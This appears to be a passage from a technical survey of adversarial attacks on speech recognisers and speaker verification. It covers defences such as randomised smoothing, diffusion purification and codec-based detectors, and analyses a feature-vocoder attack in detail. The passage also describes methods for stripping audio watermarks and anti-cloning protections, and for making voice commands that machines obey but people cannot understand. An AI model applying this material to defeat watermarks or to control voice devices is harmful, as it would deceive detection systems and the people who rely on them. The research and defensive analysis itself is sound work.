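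Voting helps little if the noise ruins every copy. With σ = 0.02, the word error rate (WER) of DeepSpeech2 on clean LibriSpeech rose from 9.7% to 63%, and a ROVER vote over 16 copies lowered it only to 50%. A majority vote over 100 whole sentences gave 69%, which was worse than no vote. Olivier and Raj therefore trained DeepSpeech2 for one more pass through the data with noise added. Together with ROVER, this gave a WER of 12%, about two points higher than without the defence. For users who could not retrain their model, they replaced the extra training with a conventional noise-reduction filter, which gave a WER of 26% for DeepSpeech2 and 15% for a Transformer recogniser that had started at 5.7%.

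The attacks covered the first 100 recordings of the test set and accounted for the defence by averaging gradients over 16 random draws of noise. An untargeted PGD attack at an SNR of 25 decibels drove the undefended DeepSpeech2 to a WER of 100%, while the smoothed versions reached 100% only at 10 to 15 decibels. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack could still succeed because it has no fixed limit on the size of its perturbation, but against the retrained model with σ = 0.02 it needed a louder perturbation, at 8 decibels instead of 27. MP3 compression, an older defence in the same comparison, already failed at 16 decibels.

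Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, with probability p above one half, the noisy recogniser's transcript of x stays within some WER of a sentence s. Olivier and Raj proved that for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ < R, the probability of staying within the same WER remains above one half, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.02 and p = 99%, R is about 0.047. Spread evenly over one second of audio, that allows a change of 0.0004 per sample, a fiftieth of the typical 0.02. Confirming p with any confidence takes thousands of runs of the recogniser for each recording, so the guarantee was mainly of theoretical interest.

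The smoothing guarantee is even less useful for resynthesised audio. For a one-second tone, the inaudible phase shift from the previous section changes the waveform by 8.9 in ℓ₂ norm, almost 200 times R. Smoothing may still work on a recording outside the guaranteed radius, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Purification with a diffusion model

AudioPure, the defence that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, also begins by adding noise, and then tries to take it away again. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates sound by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. To train such a network, researchers mix known amounts of noise into real recordings and have the network predict the noise. AudioPure runs only the last few of these steps. It first mixes noise z into the suspicious recording:

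xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x_adv + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

The constant ᾱₙ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as n grows, so a larger n means more noise and less of the original. The network ε_θ then estimates the noise in xₙ, and the program subtracts part of it:

xₙ₋₁ = (1/√αₙ) · [ xₙ − (βₙ/√(1 − ᾱₙ)) · ε_θ(xₙ, n) ] + σₙ · z′

Here βₙ is the share of noise for step n, αₙ is 1 − βₙ, and σₙ · z′ is a small amount of fresh noise. After n such steps, the program passes the result to the classifier. The random noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the network should not restore the perturbation because it learned from ordinary speech.

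On the spoken-digit classification task described above, AudioPure with n = 3 out of 200 possible steps kept 84% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with either norm, compared with 71% and 65% for adversarial training. The attacker knew the defence and computed gradients through it. On unattacked recordings AudioPure scored 97%, three points below the other classifiers. Against FAKEBOB it did worse than adversarial training, at 86% to 92%.

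The best number of noise steps, n, depends on the attack, and a defender has to choose it without knowing the attack's budget. Against ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.002, one noise step worked best, giving 94% accuracy, while ten noise steps erased part of the speech and cut accuracy to 67%. With a budget of 0.016, accuracy was 0% with one noise step and 69% with five, the best setting tested.

Recognising one of ten digits is much easier than transcribing sentences. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that the later system WavePurifier extended the approach to longer utterances, but that such defences still typically process every input with the same settings.

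Later work also suggests that AudioPure helps mainly because it adds noise. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, separately tested its two stages, adding noise and removing it, on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine speakers. A variant of PGD raised the EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. Full AudioPure with n = 1 lowered it to 3.85%, adding the noise without removing it lowered it to 4.05%, and plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it to 3.80%.

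On this task, the diffusion network added almost no protection against an attacker unaware of the defence, though it matters more when the attacker knows about it. A version that chose the amount of noise separately for each recording reached 4.05% and took about twenty times as long as AudioPure.

Bai and colleagues also tested AudioPure on 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings. It did not harm Whisper's transcripts (the WER was 3.2%, compared with 3.9% for the unprocessed audio), but the predicted quality on a five-point scale fell from 4.2 to 2.0. This drop matters mainly if people, and not just a recogniser, have to listen to the purified audio.

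### Resynthesis as a detector

*Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses a vocoder as the transformation in a before-and-after test. Because the task is speaker verification, the test compares similarity scores instead of transcripts. The system scores a recording against the enrolled speaker's voice, giving s. It then reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, rebuilds the audio with the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder, and scores the copy, giving s′. If |s − s′| exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the recording as adversarial. The defender sets the threshold using only genuine recordings, and so needs no examples of the attack.

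The experiment used 37,720 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of YouTube interviews, and an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD. With a budget of 10, evidently on the 16-bit scale of the table above, the test detected 97.3% of adversarial samples at a threshold that also flagged 5% of genuine ones. It detected 85% when the vocoder was replaced with Griffin-Lim, a classical algorithm for rebuilding the waveform, and 62% with a simple smoothing filter. Griffin-Lim disrupted the perturbations about as well as the vocoder, but it distorted genuine speech more, which made the two groups harder to separate.

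A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a system in daily use. If one recording in 1,000 is adversarial, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for each attack it catches. With a threshold that flags only 0.1% of genuine recordings, false and true alarms are about equally common, but the detection rate falls to 88.6%. If the attacker also halves the budget to 5, the detection rate falls to 68.6%.

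The vocoder copy could reveal an attack without undoing it. At a budget of 10, the attack raised the EER from 2.9% to 90.6%, and scoring the vocoder's copies instead of the recordings lowered it only to 52.2%. An attack can be detected if the copy's score shifts enough, even if the score does not return to the correct side of the decision threshold, as it must for the attack to be undone.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, replaced the vocoder with a neural codec. A codec's encoder turns short frames of sound into vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entries in learned codebooks, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. Because the codebooks have room only for what matters most to the sound, Chen and colleagues expected an inaudible perturbation to fall away. They tested 15 versions of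 six codecs on the same task, again with a budget of 10 and 5% false alarms:

| Codec | Thousand bits per second | Adversarial samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| DAC, 16 kHz version | 6 | 99.0% |
| FunCodec, best version | 16 | 98.1% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 | 92.8% |
| AcademiCodec, best version | 2 | 84.9% |
| AudioDec | 6.4 | 82.4% |
| EnCodec | 1.5 | 48.5% |

With EnCodec, the score changes of genuine and adversarial recordings overlapped too much for any threshold to separate the two groups well. Bit rate alone does not explain the ranking, since DAC and AudioDec use about the same number of bits.

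DAC, the best detector, was a poor purifier. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, it barely affected genuine speech, with an EER of 1.7%, but attacked recordings still had an EER of 18.9% after passing through it. A codec that reproduces its input faithfully will also reproduce some of the perturbation. The EER for attacked recordings was 9.9% with SpeechTokenizer and 8.7% with AcademiCodec, both well above the 3.8% with plain noise.

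All of these vocoder and codec results concern speaker verification. The closest equivalent for speech recognisers is WaveGuard's mel spectrogram defence, which also rebuilds the waveform, but it was tested on attacks in which an optimiser added noise to the audio samples. Audio from a feature-vocoder attack has already been through a vocoder, so there is less reason to expect a second pass to disturb it.

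### Removing signals that someone wanted

A purifier cannot distinguish a malicious perturbation from a protective one. Some speakers add perturbations to their own recordings to stop others from cloning their voices. The perturbation leads a cloning model to extract the wrong vocal characteristics, so the clone sounds like someone else. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested three such protections against six cloning models, using 125 sentences from 25 speakers. A speaker-verification system accepted about 10% of the clones made from protected speech. The acceptance rate rose to 59.7% when the protected recordings were first run through AudioPure, but only to about 25% with the processing used in WaveGuard.

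AudioPure did not restore the voices completely, because it made different speakers sound more alike. Fan and colleagues added a second diffusion model to correct this. It uses a rough spectrogram to bring the purified speech closer to a clean recording. They build the spectrogram from the transcript, using the average spectrum of each speech sound. They trained the model on clean speech before and after purification, so training required no protected recordings. Acceptance rose to 71.1%, and in a test with 20 listeners, the clones also sounded more like the original speakers.

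Audio watermarks have the same problem. A watermark hides a string of bits in a recording, for example to mark it as machine-generated, and a detector later reads the bits back. Özer, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking*, passed watermarked speech through voice-conversion systems with the original speaker as the target. One of the systems was kNN-VC, which uses the same WavLM features and HiFi-GAN vocoder as the feature-vocoder attack. The table gives the percentage of bits that each detector misread, where random guessing would give 50%.

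| Watermark | No processing | HiFi-GAN alone | kNN-VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT (classical method) | 14.8% | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| AudioSeal | 0.0% | 48.2% | 49.8% |
| WMCodec | 0.0% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Timbre | 0.0% | 0.6% | 50.2% |
| VoiceMark | 1.5% | 1.7% | 49.6% |

Whisper transcribed the speech almost as accurately after kNN-VC (11.5% WER) as before (11.4%), and the UTMOS score dropped only from 4.15 to 3.94. Özer and colleagues attribute the loss of the watermarks to kNN-VC's averaging of similar frames, which suppresses fine detail that the frames do not share. Ordinary noise reduction can also remove watermarks. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) found that enhancement programs built on generative language models removed them most effectively. An operator who purifies speech before recognition should therefore keep the original file for any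 later watermark check.

The watermark bits from Timbre and VoiceMark passed through HiFi-GAN almost intact. Özer and colleagues attribute Timbre's result to its reliance on HiFi-GAN. Resynthesis therefore removes hidden changes that the intermediate representation doesn't carry, but a change made within that representation can survive. This matters for most of the defences below, which make different assumptions about the perturbation.

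| Defence | What it does | Assumption about the perturbation | Task in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | trains the model on attacked recordings | it lies within the set of changes used in training | classifying ten spoken digits |
| Low-pass filtering | weakens high frequencies | it depends on frequencies that speech can spare | transcription with a small Whisper model; spoken digits |
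| WaveGuard | compares transcripts before and after a transformation | its effect on the transcript is fragile | transcription |
| Randomised smoothing with ROVER | transcribes noisy copies and votes on each word | it is small compared with the random noise | transcription |
| AudioPure | adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model | the noise swamps it, and the network does not restore it | spoken digits; speaker verification |
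| Vocoder or codec comparison | compares scores before and after resynthesis | resynthesis disrupts it but preserves the speaker's voice | speaker verification |

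## The attack on self-supervised features, step by step

The watermark results suggest that a change can survive resynthesis if it lies within the representation that the vocoder uses. Liao and colleagues put their perturbation there. Their method, the Clean-Referenced Feature-Vocoder Attack, uses three trained networks and alters none of them: WavLM-Large as the encoder E, HiFi-GAN as the vocoder V, and Whisper-small as the surrogate. The attack adjusts only δ, a table of numbers with one row per frame and one column per feature:

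x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

The features hold about three times as many numbers as the waveform, so the attacker has more values to adjust. But the vocoder, which learned to generate speech, restricts the attack because it can produce only some waveforms. The original recording x is usually not among them, since δ = 0 gives the copy V(E(x)) rather than x.

Liao and colleagues do not specify which of WavLM-Large's 24 layers supplies the features. The choice matters because Baas and colleagues needed layer 6 to keep the pitch and the voice in kNN-VC. Liao and colleagues cite kNN-VC but do not say whether they used the same layer or its adapted HiFi-GAN.

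### What a shift in the features can do

Some directions in WavLM's feature space correspond to properties of speech sounds. The consonants [b] and [p] differ in voicing, meaning whether the vocal folds vibrate, and so do [d] and [t]. With r for the feature vector of a sound, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, found that

r[b] ≈ r[p] + (r[d] − r[t])

They tested 236 such analogies on English speech. An analogy held if the computed vector resembled real examples of the sound more than examples of other sounds did. In WavLM's last layer, 92% of the analogies held, compared with none in a mel spectrogram.

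Choi and colleagues then added multiples of these difference vectors to the frames of a single speech sound and resynthesised the audio with another vocoder, Vocos. Voicing, nasality and six other properties changed gradually as the multiple grew. For example, adding the nasality vector to a [b] weakened the consonant's burst and introduced the low murmur of a nasal sound.

A feature perturbation can therefore change the words that people hear. If δ turned "bat" into "mat", "mat" would be the correct transcript of the new recording. The word error rate would still rise, because the scoring program compares the output with the original sentence. So human transcripts are more important as evidence for an attack on features than for an attack that adds faint noise.

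### The budget, worked through

The attack limits the size of δ relative to the size of the features:

‖δ‖ / ‖E(x)‖ ≤ ρ, with ρ = 0.1

Both are ℓ₂ norms taken over all frames of the recording. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A budget of 0.1 limits the total change to 10% across the whole recording, so a single frame can change by more than 10%.

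Suppose that a recording has 500 frames (ten seconds) and that every feature vector has the same norm r. Then ‖E(x)‖² = 500r², and the budget allows

‖δ‖² ≤ 0.1² × 500r² = 5r²

The attack could change all 500 frames by a tenth of their norm, or only 5 frames by their full norm. In general, it can change k frames by a fraction s of their norm as long as k · s² ≤ 5. An average English word lasts about 12.5 frames, so this budget would allow the attack to change every frame of one such word by 63% of its norm.

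A change equal to the full norm is large. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) measured the cosine similarity of random pairs of frames in XLSR-53, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. Their result implies an average of about one half. Two vectors of norm r with that similarity are about r apart. If the average is similar for WavLM's features, an attacker could stay within the budget while replacing five frames with frames from unrelated speech. Five frames last a tenth of a second, which is long enough to replace a consonant.

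The features also differ greatly in size. In layer 6 of XLSR-53, Rosina Fernandez and colleagues found one dimension with a mean of 65, while the next highest mean was 14 and the median was 0.9. For example, a vector with one entry of 65 and 1,023 entries of 1 has a norm of 72, a tenth of which is 7.2. The 1,023 smaller entries have a norm of only 32, so a change of 7.2 spread over them alone amounts to 23%. If WavLM has similar outliers, and the attack avoids them, ρ = 0.1 understates how far the other features move. The same ρ could also permit quite different changes in two encoders, or in two layers of the same one.

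### What the search minimises

Within the budget, the attack looks for the δ that minimises

−NLL(y | x_adv) + λ · [ TV(E(x) + δ) / TV(E(x)) + α · HF(x_adv) / HF(x) ]

NLL is the negative log-likelihood that Whisper-small assigns to the correct transcript y, so minimising −NLL makes that transcript less probable. The attack is untargeted. The NLL covers only the word tokens, not Whisper's language and task markers. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments, and the paper does not give the value of α.

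TV, which penalises jitter, is the average squared distance between neighbouring frames:

TV(z) = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σ ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖², summed over t = 2, …, T

Here T is the number of frames, and HF is the share of the audio's energy above 6,000 Hz, the top quarter of the spectrum. Liao and colleagues penalise HF to prevent vocoder artefacts in this range. The penalty also discourages the attack from relying on frequencies that a low-pass filter would remove.

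Both penalties are ratios to the clean recording, which is why the name includes "clean-referenced". Both keep falling below the clean recording's level, so the search is rewarded for making the features smoother, or the highest frequencies quieter, than in real speech, even where that does not make the audio more natural.

The jitter penalty partly compensates for the loose budget. For the same 500 frames of norm r, the table shows how much four perturbations add to the sum in TV if δ is unrelated to the speech's own movement from frame to frame. All four use the whole budget.

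| Perturbation | Change per affected frame | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 separate frames | r | 10r² |
| 5 consecutive frames, all shifted by the same vector | r | 2r² |
| All 500 frames, in unrelated directions | 0.1r | about 10r² |
| All 500 frames, all shifted by the same vector | 0.1r | 0 |

The penalty thus favours perturbations that vary slowly over time, but it does not prevent a large change to a few consecutive frames. It is also fairly weak. If neighbouring frames of the original have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the sum for clean speech is about 100r², and adding 10r² to this sum raises the penalty by 0.1. The attack can offset that increase by lowering the probability of every correct token by about a tenth, even if NLL is an average over tokens.

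### How the gradient reaches δ

A waveform attack needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each audio sample xₙ. The feature attack carries the calculation one stage further back, through the vocoder. For feature d of frame t, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂δₜ,d = Σₙ (∂L/∂xₙ) · (∂xₙ/∂δₜ,d)

where L is the part of the loss that depends on the audio. The first factor comes from Whisper-small and the high-frequency penalty. It describes how the loss would change if sample n rose slightly. The second comes from HiFi-GAN and describes how sample n would change if the feature rose slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole sum efficiently without listing the second set of derivatives, of which there would be 82 billion for ten seconds of speech (512,000 feature values times 160,000 samples).

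The sum also filters the gradient from Whisper-small. Part of that gradient may correspond to a pattern of changes to individual samples that no small shift in the features can produce. That part cancels out in the sum and has no effect on δ. The rest corresponds to changes that the vocoder can make to its own output, such as altering the shape of a vowel's spectrum or the noise in an "s".

The attack adds δ after the encoder, so the gradient does not have to pass through WavLM. WavLM processes the recording once, and each later step runs only the vocoder and Whisper-small. The jitter penalty depends directly on the features, so its gradient passes through neither the vocoder nor Whisper-small.

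Liao and colleagues ran 50 steps per recording, which took about ten seconds on one GPU. They do not name the optimiser or explain how they kept δ within the budget. PGD on a waveform can clip each sample separately, but this budget limits only the overall norm of δ. The usual projection for such a budget multiplies δ by ρ‖E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ whenever ‖δ‖ exceeds ρ‖E(x)‖.

### What the ablations show

On 999 recordings from the clean LibriSpeech test set, the attack raised the WER of an undefended Whisper-small from 4.75% to 75.43%. This is a white-box result, because Whisper-small was also the surrogate. For Mandarin, Liao and colleagues used a Whisper-small fine-tuned on the AISHELL-1 speech collection as the surrogate, and the attack raised the character error rate on the AISHELL-1 test set from 6.29% to 72.25%.

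Resynthesis alone could cause errors, so Liao and colleagues repeated the procedure without the −NLL term. The WER was then 6.6%, less than two percentage points above the rate for clean recordings. Encoding the speech, smoothing the features and running the vocoder therefore explain very little of the 75.43%.

This control does not test whether the direction of δ matters. Without −NLL, the search only reduces the two penalties, so δ may be small or harmless. A random δ with the same norm would be a better comparison, but the paper does not report one. The nearest substitute is a study on disguising speakers' voices. *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024* (Li, Cai et al., 2024) added uniform random noise of up to 32 to each WavLM feature, ran kNN-VC and generated audio with HiFi-GAN. The WER rose from 3.33% to 11.00%, which suggests that random changes do much less damage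 than computed ones. But kNN-VC averages real frames, which can repair some of the damage. The submission also does not report the size of the noise relative to the features, so it may be far from ρ = 0.1.

Less expectedly, removing either or both of the penalties lowered the WER as well as the predicted quality. Liao and colleagues suggest that the penalties guide δ towards features that the vocoder handles well. That may be right, but it cannot be true of the best possible attack. Any δ that the search can reach with the penalties is also available without them, so removing them cannot raise the lowest achievable −NLL. Either 50 steps were too few to find the better solutions, or a lower probability for the correct transcript did not always mean more wrong words. A stronger optimiser could reverse the result.

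In a separate test, lowering the weight λ increased the WER slightly, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both findings could hold if a light penalty helps the search and a heavier one restricts it. But the differences at low values of λ were marginal and could also be noise.

Raising the budget ρ, which was tested at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, increased the WER further but made the audio substantially worse. The number of frames that the attack could change by their full norm grows with ρ², so out of 500 frames it rises from 5 at ρ = 0.1 to 125 at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1.0, the attack could set every feature to zero.

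### Predicted sound quality

Liao and colleagues scored the audio with the three quality predictors described earlier and compared it with five other attacks. MI-FGSM is a variant of PGD that accumulates gradients from earlier steps, and VMI-FGSM also uses gradients at nearby points to make the update direction more stable. SlothSpeech is designed to slow the recogniser down, and Muting Whisper is the attack with an audible prefix. The WER column shows results for Whisper-small without a defence.

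| Attack | WER | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 3.07 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.73 |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50% | 2.90 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| PGD | 61.06% | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.52 |

The feature-vocoder attack lowered predicted quality by 0.12 to 0.19 points relative to clean speech, less than any of the attacks that add noise throughout the recording. VMI-FGSM and MI-FGSM caused slightly more errors but lowered quality by more than a point on two of the predictors. The feature attack's advantage on an undefended recogniser is therefore in quality, and it causes more errors than the other attacks only when the recogniser is defended.

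The way Liao and colleagues tuned the attacks affects this comparison. They tried several strengths of each attack on separate recordings, discarded settings that scored below 2.5 on any predictor, and kept the setting with the highest error rate on the surrogate. This rule favours settings that cause more errors even if they lower quality to 2.5, and two of the waveform attacks ended up almost exactly there. A weaker MI-FGSM would have sounded better and caused fewer errors. The table compares strong versions of each attack, but does not show which attack sounds best at a given error rate. Some of the feature attack's small loss in quality may also come from resynthesis rather than δ, but the comparison has no scores for a plain vocoder copy to check this.

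The predictors can be wrong. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) searched for poor-quality audio that UTMOS would rate highly. In one version, they changed a spectrogram, generated the audio with HiFi-GAN and passed gradients back through the vocoder, much as the feature-vocoder attack does. The UTMOS score stayed high while the audio moved far from the original according to PESQ, which compares two recordings.

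DNSMOS can also score speech too low. In one example from *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, adding noise with a peak 36 decibels below that of the speech cut the predicted overall quality from 3.73 to 1.0.

These failures came from searches that used the predictor's own gradients. Liao and colleagues used the predictors only to choose settings and score the results, so δ was not directly optimised to exploit them. Huang and Toda also do not reject UTMOS as a passive measure. Still, their listening test gives reason not to assume that a vocoder always produces clean speech. They searched for changes that would lower the UTMOS score while staying close to the original spectrogram. Fourteen listeners rated the HiFi-GAN versions 2.24 and 1.96 out of 5 at two settings, compared with 4.46 for the originals.

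### What ten listeners heard

In the human study, ten volunteers each evaluated two sets of 100 samples. In the first set, they compared clean recordings with their adversarial versions and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. In the second, they heard only adversarial recordings and flagged any with noticeable distortion or suspicious artefacts, leaving 92% unflagged.

The 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same listeners would have heard a difference between two identical files. When Qin and colleagues ran that control, their listeners judged identical files to be the same only 85% of the time. If Liao and colleagues' volunteers were equally prone to imagining differences, 86% would mean that the attack was practically inaudible. But if they would have judged 99% of identical pairs to be the same, they noticed something in about one adversarial pair in eight.

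A tendency to answer "identical" can also make changes look inaudible. The DNSMOS study gave 35 people 30 pairs, 21 with an adversarial recording and 9 identical. Each person got between 8 and 17 answers right, and someone who always answered "identical" would have got 9. The identical pairs make it possible to detect this tendency. One of them drew ten reports of a difference, and no adversarial pair drew more.

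*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises caution in inferring that two systems are equivalent because a test found no significant difference. It also asks researchers to report the number of listeners, samples and ratings, the exact question and the statistical test. Liao and colleagues report the number of listeners and samples, but no statistical test or confidence interval. They also do not describe the listeners' equipment or familiarity with altered audio, or say whether the pairs judged different were concentrated in a few recordings. The 1,000 judgements came from only ten people and are not independent, because each person brought the same hearing and habits to all 100 pairs.

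The transcription test matters more for the central claim. The volunteers also transcribed the adversarial recordings, with a WER of 5.47%, compared with 75.43% for Whisper-small. If δ had mostly turned words into other words, as the directions found by Choi and colleagues could, the volunteers would have made far more errors. So the perturbation leaves nearly all of the words intelligible to people, even if some listeners notice a change in the sound.

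The human figure could be too favourable for two reasons. People use context to fill in unclear sounds, so a listener who hears "the mat flew out of the cave" may well write "bat". The paper also does not report whether the volunteers had already heard clean versions of the recordings they transcribed. Neither is likely to account for a gap of 70 percentage points. The paper gives no human WER for clean recordings, so some of the 5.47% may be ordinary typing and listening mistakes.

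### Through a loudspeaker

In all of the tests so far, the recogniser received the audio as a digital file. Playing a recording aloud changes it: the loudspeaker alters the balance of frequencies, the room adds echoes, and the microphone adds noise of its own. Qin and colleagues found that their masked examples, which always worked as files, never worked in simulated rooms. To fix this, they had to optimise over many simulated rooms at once:

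minimise the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over random rooms t

where f is the recogniser and y the sentence that the attacker wants. Between 50% and 65% of the resulting examples succeeded in rooms that the search had not used, depending on how loud the perturbation could be and whether it also had to stay hidden under the speech.

Liao and colleagues made no such adjustment. They generated adversarial versions of 100 English utterances from three speakers with the same procedure as before, played them through a loudspeaker in a room and recorded them on smartphones. The volume stayed fixed, and the phone's microphone faced the loudspeaker. The recogniser had a WER of 7.45% on clean speech recorded this way and 78.23% on the adversarial versions.

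The gap is too large to blame on the loudspeaker or the room. It is also consistent with how the attack works. The perturbation is part of the speech sounds, so a playback system that preserves the words may preserve much of the perturbation too. This explanation is untested, and the comparison with Qin and colleagues does not establish it, because their attack had to produce an exact sentence chosen in advance. An untargeted attack only has to cause errors, and many of them may remain even if the perturbation is partly damaged.

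Waveform attacks can also work through the air, but they are hard to hide. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes successful attacks that people still heard as noise. Giving more weight to concealment made the noise less noticeable, but the number of steps grew exponentially and the perturbations never became imperceptible. The feature-vocoder attack may be harder to notice, though Liao and colleagues ran their listening tests on the digital files, not on the smartphone recordings.

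The loudspeaker test was also small. Liao and colleagues call it preliminary and leave other rooms, distances, volumes and background noise to later work. Their control was clean speech that had not been through the vocoder, so it does not measure how much resynthesis and playback together would harm recognition without an attack. They do not name the recogniser, calling it only the target system. If it was Whisper-small, the test shows that the perturbation still works after playback, but not that it transfers to another model.

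## Adversarial speech made with other generators

WavLM and HiFi-GAN are one pair of networks among many that can take speech apart and rebuild it. Other researchers have built attacks on text-to-speech models, models of prosody and audio compressors. Most of these attacks fit the formula that Liao and colleagues use:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

Here E turns a recording into a representation, D turns the representation back into sound, and the attacker searches for δ. If E and D each leave the audio unchanged, the formula reduces to the waveform attack x + δ.

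The representation an attacker perturbs determines which sounds the attack can produce. A waveform attack can produce any recording within its perturbation limit, but most of those recordings contain hiss. An attack on pitch and timing values can only change how a sentence is delivered, which keeps the result close to natural speech. But it may be unable to produce any recording that the recogniser gets wrong.

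The units of the perturbation budget also depend on which representation is perturbed. Limits of 0.1 on the relative change to WavLM features, 0.5 on each latent value of a text-to-speech model and 1.0 on each latent value of a codec are on unrelated scales, so such attacks have to be compared by their finished audio.

### Commands that only machines understand

The earliest related attacks worked on cepstral coefficients, the usual input to speech recognisers before neural networks. To compute them, a program measures the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, takes logarithms, applies a cosine transform and keeps roughly the first dozen numbers. These describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which distinguishes one vowel from another, and leave out pitch and fine detail.

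Since the coefficients leave out so much, many different sounds share nearly the same ones. Hidden voice commands, published in 2016, exploited this. The attacker computed the coefficients of a spoken command and generated a sound that matched them, without restoring the information they leave out. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023), reviewing earlier attacks in *SMACK*, note that recognisers could still transcribe the result but people could not understand it. The usual adversarial example has the opposite aim, which is to make recognisers mistranscribe speech that people still understand.

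Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, pursued the same reversed aim with a neural text-to-speech model, Tacotron 2. This model turns each letter of a text into a vector, computes a spectrogram from the vectors, and passes the spectrogram to a vocoder. ALIF starts from the vectors e for a command such as "open the door" and adds δ to them:

x′ = V(B(D(e + δ)))

D computes the spectrogram, B blurs it and V is the vocoder. The search moves the spectrogram as far as possible from the clear command's spectrogram while keeping the length similar. The program sends candidates to the recognition service and keeps those the service still transcribes as the command, since the loss has no term for the transcript.

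Cheng and colleagues argue that the text vectors lie close to the representation in which a recogniser separates one word from another, so changing them takes fewer trials than changing audio samples. They tested ten commands and two sentences on services from Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent, in seven settings, and kept the best of ten attempts for each target. With up to 50 queries per attempt, the attack succeeded on about 91% of targets on average. The paper's summary gives 95.8%, which matches the best settings. The authors also highlight single-query attacks in the summary, but the average success rate with one query was 33%.

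ALIF's results show that a recogniser can follow speech too distorted for a person to understand, which matters for devices that act on spoken commands. They are of little use for testing transcription accuracy, because they don't show that a recogniser mishears clear speech.

### Synthetic sentences and altered prosody

An attacker can also make adversarial speech without an original recording. *Synthesising Audio Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates speech for a given text from a vector of hidden variables. Different vectors produce different renderings of the same sentence. The attack uses a form of gradient descent to search for a rendering that the recogniser transcribes wrongly.

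There is no x to compare against, so a distance limit has no meaning, and the correct transcript is the text that the attacker gave the synthesiser. Human transcripts are therefore even more important here than for an attack that starts from real speech.

Yu and colleagues kept the original speaker and sentence and changed only the prosody. Their generator G rebuilds a recording from three inputs:

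x′ = G(t₀, x₀, p)

The text t₀ determines the words, and wav2vec 2.0 features from the original recording x₀ determine the voice. The attack changes only the vector p, which controls pitch, loudness and timing from frame to frame. A vocoder called WaveGlow produces the sound.

SMACK is black-box: the attacker sees the transcripts that a recogniser returns, but no gradients. A genetic algorithm first tries many versions of p, recombines the better ones and varies the length of the vector. A second stage then estimates a gradient from trial and error. It adds K random vectors uₖ to p, scaled by a small σ, and checks how the loss L changes:

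∇L ≈ (1/σK) · Σ L(G(t₀, x₀, p + σuₖ), t) · uₖ

The sum gives more weight to directions that raise the loss, so the search moves in the direction opposite to the sum. The loss measures how far the transcript is from the attacker's chosen sentence t, in both spelling and pronunciation. Edit distance alone puts "book" no closer to "back" than to "ok", although "book" and "back" sound more alike and are easier to confuse.

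The tests used 500 recordings with five chosen sentences each. Across five recognisers, three of them commercial, 84.9% of attempts produced exactly the chosen sentence, after about 1,157 queries on average. Success was more likely when the chosen sentence resembled the original in spelling or pronunciation. This fits the method, because changing only pitch and timing can more easily make a word sound like a similar one than like an arbitrary one.

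The audio had a mean NISQA score of 3.31. This may overstate its quality, because the search included NISQA in its loss and so favoured audio that scored well on it. Yu and colleagues call the score comparable to normal speech, but their reference score of 3.37 comes from a different collection of recordings, of actors expressing emotions.

The SMACK listening study is better evidence. Its 168 participants transcribed the SMACK examples with a WER of 4.7%, against 2.2% for the originals and 18.8% for examples made with Carlini and Wagner's waveform attack. They rated the three groups 3.58, 3.77 and 1.89 out of 5, respectively. Each group contained only four clips, though, so the results may not generalise to the 2,500 attempts.

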